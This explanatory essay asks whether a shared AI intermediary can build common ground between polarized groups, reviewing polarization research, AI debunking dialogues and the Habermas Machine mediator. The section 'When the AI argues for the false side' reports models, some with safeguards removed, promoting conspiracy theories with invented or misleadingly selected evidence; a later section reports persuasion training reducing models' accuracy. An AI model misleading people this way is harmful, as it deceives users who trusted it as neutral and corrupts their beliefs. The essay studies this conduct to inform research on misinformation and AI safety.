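# Can one shared AI intermediary create common ground between polarized groups?

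## What would it mean for one AI to create common ground?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are examples. On the social network X, a user who doubts a claim can write "@grok is this true?" underneath it and usually get an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of these requests, cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a second bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Both Republicans and Democrats make them. Social media platforms have meanwhile moved away from human fact-checkers, partly because of political pressure in the United States, according to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026).

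A shared AI intermediary is a single system that people from opposing groups consult, or that writes or selects what both groups see. It might give divided groups some common ground, but it is unclear whether agreement reached that way would be worth much.

*Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Shearer, 2025) reports that 80% of 9,482 US adults surveyed by Pew Research Center held this view, almost the same share as in 2016. Of those, 67% said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, 53% said it was that they get different information altogether, and 40% gave both as major reasons. These are the public's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that an AI that gives everyone the same information would directly address only the second reason.

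### Belief polarization and affective polarization

Belief polarization is a gap between groups in what they hold to be true or right. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (Rekker, 2024) measures beliefs about what is true separately from convictions about what is right. It cites 2016 figures showing a factual gap, in which 83% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans believed that human activity causes global warming. How much a government should spend to stop the warming is a question about what is right.

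Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other group, regardless of how far apart the groups' beliefs are. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) describe the usual measure, the feeling thermometer, in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*. Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the other party's rating from the rating of the respondent's own party. In US election surveys, the average difference rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people grew colder toward the other party. Iyengar and colleagues point out that hostility can grow while divisions over issues shrink.

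### Three things "common ground" can mean

"Common ground" can mean shared factual beliefs, a statement that both sides accept, or less hostility between them. These don't always occur together, as an argument about immigration shows, though people tend to assume they do.

Common ground could start with agreement on facts. Phillips (2025) reports a Pew estimate that 15.4% of US residents were foreign-born in June 2025, down from a record 15.8%. Pew's researchers caution that part of the recent decline may come from fewer immigrants answering the survey behind the estimate (inewsource, 2025). If an AI got everyone, left and right, to believe the right number, what would change?

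Rekker's experiment comes close to testing this. Rekker recruited 2,253 American voters in January 2022 and, after a short arithmetic screening, randomly assigned 2,054 of them to three groups. Before giving their views, one group read official figures, including the statement that immigrants make up 26% of the population. (This is higher than Pew's figure because Rekker's survey also counted immigrants' children.) Democrats and Republicans already had similar and fairly accurate beliefs about this number, but they disagreed about the ideal number. Reading the figure didn't narrow that disagreement or the gap over whether to admit more immigrants, and it had no detectable effect on hostility between the two sides.

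Democrats and Republicans who learned that defense takes 11% of the federal budget moved closer together on how large that share should be. But the same information also increased the difference in warmth that respondents felt toward supporters and opponents of higher spending by about five degrees.

Earlier work on immigration suggests the same. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) ran experiments in four national surveys between 2006 and 2010 and told some non-Hispanic respondents that about 12 in every 100 US residents were immigrants. In 2006, people who got the correction wanted slightly tighter limits on immigration than people who had only guessed the number. In 2008, people who got the figure wanted slightly looser limits. The pooled 2010 surveys showed no clear effect. One explanation Hopkins and colleagues offer is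 that people who dislike immigration guess high because they dislike it, so correcting the guess doesn't change their attitude. The published version, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), covers seven experiments over 11 years.

Facts sometimes change policy views. Rekker cites a California experiment in which Republicans became more favorable to a progressive income tax after learning how unequal incomes in their state were, and the gap between the parties shrank. An AI that corrects factual errors would probably help more in some political disputes than in others.

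Two people can agree on a statement for different reasons. Suppose Ruth thinks a tenth of the population is foreign-born and her neighbor Carl thinks it is a third. Both could sign the sentence "The government should decide every asylum claim within a year", Ruth because she wants refugees to get their papers sooner and Carl because he wants failed applicants to leave sooner. A legislator could act on their joint text, even though neither has learned anything about the figure or needs to like the other any better.

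Hostility can also fall without any agreed text. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants had short, structured conversations with AI chatbots that played a member of one party or the other. Affective polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations. An opponent who agreed with participants made them warmer toward the other party, while a fellow partisan who disagreed mostly made them cooler toward their own. Both changes count as progress because the thermometer measure is the difference between people's ratings of the two parties, but only the added warmth sounds like common ground.

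### Why a private answer is not enough

Philosophers and linguists use "common ground" in a stricter sense, which exposes a gap in the idea of a shared intermediary. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts from common belief. A group has a common belief in a claim if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this differs from everyone merely holding the same belief, using the example of strangers from around the world who all know English but can't use it to talk to each other until they find out that the others know it too.

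Say Ruth and Carl each ask the same chatbot at home what share of US residents are foreign-born, and both get 15.4%. Their beliefs now match, but they will argue at a town meeting much as they did before, because Ruth doesn't know that Carl has seen the figure, and Carl doesn't know whether Ruth would accept a number from a chatbot. If he quotes it, she may suspect that he asked a leading question.

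What would fix this? The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out an answer from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that common ground rests on a shared basis, meaning some event or fact that does three things:

1. Each person has information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each person that they both have this information.
3. The basis indicates to each person that the claim is true.

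Two private chats don't meet the conditions, because they are separate events and Ruth and Carl have each seen only their own. A public reply from Grok, under a post that both are visibly reading, meets the first two conditions. The third is met only if Ruth and Carl both trust Grok and each knows that the other does. Stalnaker observes that even the most closed-minded listener who hears something said comes to believe that it has been said. So if Carl thinks Grok is biased, the public reply makes it common ground that Grok answered 15.4%, but the figure itself stays in dispute.

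This matters outside philosophy because people act on what they think others believe. In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) designed a field experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan around this idea. Their premise is that privately telling a woman how much support there is for women's political activism may not change what she does if she assumes that everyone around her still misjudges that support.

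Stalnaker softens the requirement by allowing people to take an assumption into the common ground temporarily without believing it, as negotiators do when they agree to work from one side's budget figures. In practice, a strong enough expectation about what others accept is also sufficient, without an infinite series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Personalization could work against common ground. In *Filter Babel*, a thought experiment, Sarkar (2026) imagines a near future in which AI generates everything a person reads and watches for that person alone. On this account, a conversation with an AI companion may be rich, but it connects the person to no one else and gives them nothing to talk about with others. People who use the same AI need not get the same answers. If a chatbot tailors its replies to Ruth and Carl using information about each of them, they may share little beyond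 the chatbot itself.

### Three roles for an intermediary

In its most familiar role, the AI answers individuals who ask a question or defend a belief. It can respond to each person's particular reasons, which no broadcast can do. But these exchanges are private, so even if the AI corrects everyone, nobody sees the others being corrected.

An AI can also draft statements for a group. Such a system, called an AI mediator, turns the members' differing opinions into a text meant to win wide agreement. Members can see the text and who endorsed it, so they gain mutual knowledge with almost no extra effort. But the text may be vague, or mean different things to different signers, like the sentence about asylum claims.

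In the third role, the AI writes or ranks what everyone sees. Examples include Grok's public replies and the systems that order social media feeds. *Bridging Systems*, a working paper, defines bridging systems as those that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. Its examples include feed ranking, software for civic forums and human-led group discussions. Bridging-based ranking orders content by how much people who usually disagree both approve of it. Weyl and colleagues propose also labeling each post with the communities that accept it, so that readers learn what others think along with the content. This is a direct attempt to create the missing mutual knowledge. However, public answers vary widely in how many people see them. *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that its replies often reach only small audiences.

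### The worry on the other side

If both sides learn from one source, its mistakes become everyone's.

Suppose the intermediary confuses two definitions and tells the whole country that 26% of residents were born abroad. If only Carl's side relied on it, Ruth's side would object and somebody would eventually check the census, but if both sides rely on it, nobody objects. Agreement between opponents is normally good evidence for a claim, because they draw on different sources and have every reason to catch each other's mistakes. It loses that value to the extent that both sides got the claim from the same place. The people involved wouldn't notice the problem either, because a shared mistake feels the same to them as shared knowledge. In Stalnaker's formal account, a group's common belief can be false, but the group always commonly believes that whatever it commonly believes is true.

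The Argument's essay *Are you there Grok?* argues that a handful of AI systems are rebuilding the shared reality that social media broke up, but concedes that a shared reality need not be a true one. Having several companies in the market may do little to prevent shared errors, since their models learn from overlapping text and their researchers come from the same small labor market. The essay offers some reassurance that the errors lean toward mainstream opinion and away from conspiracy theories, but gives no count to support this. Even if this is right, mainstream errors are the ones people are least likely to challenge.

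### Errors of fact and narrowed values

"Mistake" has a clear meaning only for some questions. *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024) makes the usual distinction between statements of fact, which objective evidence can prove or disprove, and statements of opinion, which depend on personal values and preferences. The share of residents born abroad is a question of fact, so an AI's answer can be wrong by a measurable amount. How many immigrants the country should admit is a question of value, and there is no agreed answer to score the AI against.

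A shared AI may still narrow the range of views people consider on the second kind of question. If millions of people with different traditions and interests ask one system how to think about immigration, they may come away with the same few considerations in the same order, and positions that the system rarely mentions may drop out of the debate. In a small, informal test described in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. She found that all three tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. Readers who think those values are correct should see the problem as clearly as readers who don't, because people who hear the same values everywhere have fewer ways to find out what is wrong with them.

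The two kinds of question are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, ordinary people's random mistakes and mistakes from partisan bias were both more common than their correct answers. Professionals also have trouble. *Fact-check?* cites a study in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, while Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. This could mean that Grok did about as well as a professional, or that many of the posts had no settled answer. Even the immigration figure could defensibly be 15% or 26%, depending on whether children are counted.

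Some designs turn the distinction into a rule. Weyl and colleagues revive the principles of the Hutchins Commission, an American inquiry into press freedom that reported in 1947. The commission wanted the press to separate news from opinion, to treat as news what a diverse society can agree on, and to represent divisive opinion with balance. For questions of value, requiring balance directly addresses narrowing. The test for news is riskier because it treats agreement across divides as the mark of a fact, so a false claim would pass if a single source had misled both sides into believing it.

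## Does talking with an AI make people's beliefs more accurate?

Talking with an AI usually makes people's beliefs more accurate when the AI argues for what is true. In a debunking dialogue, a person explains why they believe something false, and an AI answers those particular reasons with evidence. In experiments since 2024, one such conversation has repeatedly lowered belief in a false claim, usually by 5 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. These conversations often took less than ten minutes. But an AI can raise belief in a false claim by about as much if it is instructed to.

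Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Such beliefs are a demanding test because many psychologists thought they satisfied a need for control, certainty or belonging and were therefore nearly immune to evidence.

### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed the simpler explanation that earlier corrections had achieved so little because they were too general. Two people may both think that the US government staged the September 11 attacks, one because of how a certain building fell and the other because of stock trades in the days before. A leaflet about the building doesn't address the second person's reason. Committed believers also often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A language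 model can draw on a great deal of information to respond to whatever the person brings up.

The first study, in January 2024, went like this:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, in their own words, and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, condensed this into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
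3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of them to discuss the theory with the AI. The other 40% chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
4. After three rounds of conversation, participants rated the same sentence again.

In the first group, the AI had instructions to persuade the person out of the belief, and it had their reasons and rating from the start. Participants knew they were talking to a machine. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

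The results cover only people who believed a conspiracy theory. Of 1,055 Americans who completed the opening questions, 72% described a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher. Most of the rest said they believed no such theory or described something the AI did not classify as one.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among people who talked about something else. In relative terms, it fell by 21% in the first group and 1% in the second. A second study, with slightly different wording, found a difference of 12.3 points and a relative fall of 19%, hence the often-quoted figure of about 20%. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory changed sides, ending up below 50, while the rest still thought it at least as likely to be true as false.

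Belief had not drifted back when Costello and colleagues contacted the participants again after ten days and after two months. About 14% did not answer, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, a difference of 12.7 points would have remained. Belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. It also fell for political theories, by about 11 points for those about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and about 12 for those about COVID-19.

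The effect also spread to theories the AI had never mentioned. Participants in the first study rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the ones they had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 after an unrelated chat. A difference of about 5 points remained two months later.

After the dialogue, people were also more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed the theory, and to unfollow accounts that promoted it. This looks less like common ground, since someone who gives up a false belief may have less patience with people who still hold it.

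None of this would be a gain in accuracy if the AI had persuaded people with false claims. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from example conversations about the main kinds of conspiracy theory, rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative slant. The sample is small, and the subjects are mostly old ones with plenty of debunking material available. True conspiracy theories would be a harder test, because an AI told to argue against them is being told to mislead. About 1% of participants had named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose slightly, if anything, but with so few people the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

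### Problems with the data, and later checks

All these figures come from the article as first published. In June 2026 *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the authors had found two problems. The code for the published analysis did not apply the rules for including participants as the article described, and an error in merging code had left extra, spliced rows in the public dataset. Both problems made some of the article's exact numbers hard to reproduce.

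The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from*. The corrected screening leaves 748 people in the first study, down from 774 in the article, and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 in the article's summary. The new summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted two months. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction or ruled on the new analysis. Losing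 about 7% of the participants is unlikely to erase an effect this large, but the exact figures above are provisional.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This is encouraging, although the article gives no sample sizes or effects.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at visitors to DebunkBot, a public website where anyone can have the same kind of conversation, rather than at the data that *Science* was examining. After talking to the AI, 61% of the visitors were less certain of their theory, 23% had not moved and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to start and finish at a certainty of 100. There was no control group and some visitors were probably joking, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the public is less cooperative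 than paid participants.

The better evidence comes from the experiments below. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a hand in many of them, but not in all.

### Why the conversations work

An AI might persuade people because it offers good evidence, because they regard a machine as neutral, or because a patient, friendly conversation makes them less defensive. The reason matters for a shared intermediary because, if the effect came from a reputation for neutrality, it could disappear among Republicans or Democrats as soon as their party decided that the AI was biased.

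Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the possible causes one at a time. Their first experiment compared eight versions of the procedure among 1,290 believers. In one version, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, they were told to treat the exchange as a debate. Other versions had the AI inform people without trying to persuade them, or halved the length of its replies. Two more changed how and when participants rated their belief, in case the questionnaire had produced the original result. The effect persisted in all of these versions.

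An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, found no detectable effect on belief when the AI had to persuade people without facts or arguments. The AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it could not explain why. The 2026 version more cautiously describes the effect as substantially smaller than in the standard dialogue.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, compared the dialogue with a single message that the AI wrote in reply to the person's reasons. The single message also worked. This is encouraging for public fact-checks, such as Grok's replies on X or AI-written notes under posts, which also consist of one short text. But unlike the experiment's message, they can't be tailored to each reader.

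Who people think they are talking to also seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI, though everyone was talking to GPT-4o. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in words that showed they took it for a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and by about 5 for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, and the label made no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, went further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* and concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

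A reputation for bias does weaken the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful. Without any warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with declines among both Democrats and Republicans.

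Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the other party. They also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). In this group agreement fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without the warning. These participants stayed engaged, and they wrote and argued more. The AI still kept most of its effect, which suggests that evidence can persuade people even when they have a good deal of distrust for its source. But the warning was a single short message, and hearing the same thing from one's own party for years might weaken the effect more.

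### Partisan claims and breaking news

Shaye-Ann Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether AI could weaken a belief that divides the parties. In two experiments before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One AI answered each person's claim with facts, and another also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both lowered confidence in the fraud claims, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Appealing to values did not significantly increase the effect. Confidence fell most among people who had been most convinced of fraud at the start.

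Debunking can also reduce hostility. In an experiment with 1,224 US adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered that belief compared with two control groups. Among participants who initially viewed Jews unfavorably, it also improved attitudes toward Jews. The false belief was an accusation against a group, so correcting it removed a reason for dislike. Most factual disagreements between Republicans and Democrats don't involve such an accusation. In Rekker's experiment, for instance, a correct immigration figure had no detectable effect on hostility.

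An AI can offer little evidence about breaking news, because little is available yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether an AI could still reduce conspiracy beliefs within days of two shootings: the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants (472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second) held some conspiratorial view of the event. Some discussed it with an AI, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else.

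The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated conversation did after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after Kirk's death. The fixed list lowered it much less. A list can't address a particular person's suspicion, and tailoring probably matters more than back-and-forth, given how well a single tailored message worked in *Just the Facts*.

The gunman in the Trump shooting left no manifesto and few clues, so in conversations about it the AI relied less on facts than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence and asked what would change their minds. This is a reasonable way to make beliefs more accurate, because the accurate position at that stage was to be unsure. The risk is that an AI instructed to reduce conspiracy belief would have argued in much the same way if there had been a real, undiscovered plot.

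The evidence that debunking dialogues build lasting resistance to new conspiracy theories is mixed. Costello and colleagues checked whether the effect carried over to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities charged another man with trying to kill him. People who had been through the earlier debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new case. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a later attack on a church in Michigan and found no such effect, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

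### When the AI argues for the false side

In all the experiments so far, the AI had instructions to argue for the accurate position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it argues for a conspiracy theory. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI, with equal odds, to argue for or against that theory.

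For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. It lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. The difference in size between the two effects was within the margin of error.

Truth had some advantage in producing large changes of belief. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. But participants did not seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. They judged it about equally unbiased in both cases. They rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for it.

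Removing the safeguards was unnecessary. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

The third experiment added a truth constraint, which told the AI to persuade only with claims it took to be accurate. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, roughly two-thirds less than before, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against one. False claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and it often ended up arguing against it.

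An AI under a truth constraint can still mislead people with true statements. It could tell someone who doubts the moon landing that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the broadcast, which is true but doesn't prove the landing was faked. Costello and colleagues found signs of this in conversations where the AI promoted conspiracy theories. Even the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief, by about 5 points with the truth constraint and by 11 or 12 without it. Checking an AI's claims one by one would miss such cases.

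The fourth experiment compared four of the most capable models available at the time. Their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results for models told to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
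| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, despite its instructions, and people believed the theory less afterward. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions, but at the time the other three models did follow them. Claude raised belief in the theory at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though a far smaller share of its claims were false, which is consistent with the point that true claims can also mislead people.

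The effects were reversible. After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had another AI rebut the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from people who knew exactly which claims were false. Nobody would have a correction ready if a shared intermediary made an unintentional error.

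Participants' willingness to post about a theory changed differently from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to post it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After the AI argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favor rose by 9 points at most. If real posts follow the same pattern, private conversations with an AI would spread doubts about false claims more readily than the claims themselves. Those posts might then create some of the mutual knowledge that private chats don't.

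People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more easily in both directions. Political identity did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, so Democrats and Republicans seem about equally open to being corrected or misled by the same AI.

### Does a more persuasive AI become less accurate?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that making an AI more persuasive so that it can correct more people may also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked by getting the models to include more information, and where they increased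 persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy. One likely reason is that a model trained or prompted to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models again persuaded mainly with facts and evidence. But in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. An intermediary that made each side's case on request could therefore give one side less accurate information than the other, even if it was equally polite to both.

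The truth constraint reduced false claims without a detectable loss of persuasive power against conspiracy theories, probably because the AI was arguing for conclusions that are true and well documented. Accurate evidence for such conclusions is plentiful, so an AI gains little by inventing more. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is worse when the conclusion is false, or when it is a political position that facts alone can't settle. A developer who rewarded a model for changing minds on all sorts of questions would risk making it less accurate on many of them.

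Readers don't reliably notice the difference. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for verifying answers can make people more skeptical.

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news don't instruct it to persuade them of anything, so its ordinary behavior may matter more than any of these extremes. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, using false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI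 summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is a concern because people see them even when they haven't chosen to consult an AI.

### One person at a time

In nearly all these experiments, one person talks to an AI about one claim, and the researchers measure whether that person moves toward the answer the researchers have chosen as correct. This is a sensible way to study accuracy when the answer is clear, as it is for the moon landing. The answer is less clear for some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's six misconceptions, which they defined by the consensus among orthodox academic economists. Ruth and Carl might both accept that consensus on whether tax cuts pay for themselves, but Carl might reject it on whether "Buy American" policies make the country richer.

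The participants were also paid. Costello and colleagues doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and the visitors to DebunkBot suggest that they were right. In Dollman's data, 68% of those who gave a party were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 11.5% were Republicans or leaned Republican. More visitors had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. A tool that mostly attracts one side could make its users' beliefs more accurate without making the country less divided.

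More accurate beliefs don't necessarily bring two sides closer together, even when both take part. In the experiments on breaking news, Republicans started out believing the conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats did. The dialogue lowered belief by roughly the same number of points in both parties, so the gap between them probably stayed about as wide. The election experiments included only Republicans who believed there had been fraud. Any fall in their belief would narrow the gap with Democrats, but only one side would be moving. If an AI publicly corrected one party's favorite claims much more often than the other's, many people in that party would conclude that it was biased, even if the corrections were right.

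An experiment on common ground would need to recruit both people like Ruth and people like Carl. Each would talk to the same AI about the same disputed claim, and the researchers would measure how far apart their beliefs were before and after. They would then ask what each person thinks the other now believes.

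## Can an AI write a statement that both sides accept?

An AI can write a statement that both sides accept, at least in small groups of people who disagree without being enemies. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Unlike most of the debunking experiments, it brings people like Ruth and Carl into the same procedure. But it looks for a text they can both accept and doesn't check whether their beliefs are true. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

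### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants in the UK. A typical group had five members, who spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. For each question, the procedure went like this:

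1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model read all the paragraphs and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates, going by what that member had written.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and picked a winner. It repeated this to produce a few winning statements.
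5. The members read these statements and ranked them. Their real rankings decided which one went back to the group.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of that statement.
7. The system wrote revised statements that took the critiques into account, the members ranked those, and each member chose between the best original and the best revision.

Human mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side in private before proposing something to everyone. The practice is called caucus mediation.

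### A small election

To see how the system combines rankings, suppose Ruth, Carl and their neighbor Maya discuss asylum policy, and the model writes only three candidates:

- A: Admit more refugees, and decide every claim within a year.
- B: Keep admissions as they are, and decide every claim within a year.
- C: Admit fewer refugees, and decide every claim within a year.

The smaller model reads their paragraphs and predicts these rankings:

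| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Carl | C | B | A |
| Maya | B | A | C |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs:

- B beats A by two to one, because Carl and Maya prefer it.
- B beats C by two to one, because Ruth and Maya prefer it.
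- A beats C by two to one, because Ruth and Maya prefer it.

B wins both of its contests, so the group sees B. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, rates each chain by its narrowest win, and ranks the statement with the stronger chains higher. It also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

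The outcome depends on the predictions. If Maya actually prefers A to B, A beats both of its rivals by two to one and the system has picked the wrong winner. The members' votes can only partly correct this, because members can choose only from the statements they see.

### Did it beat human mediators?

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The comparison covers only first drafts, because neither the AI nor the human mediators could revise their statements after hearing critiques.

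The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), and participants tended to like longer statements, but participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

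In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used them.

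The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so that a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average in the three experiments. In one of them, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But in 60% of rounds participants said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's.

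Reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups closer together. Another 372 people read and rated each other's paragraphs without seeing a group statement, and their groups stayed as divided as before. But a good statement from a human may work as well as one from an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's main advantage may therefore be that it takes seconds and costs little.

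### Whose views the statements reflected

A system that maximizes approval could write just what the majority wants. To check for this, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each group statement. The minority was the smaller side within a group on one question, and could be a single person.

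Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned toward the majority, so the minority had more to criticize. The measure is rough, since a text's place on the line matched its writer's own rating only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64).

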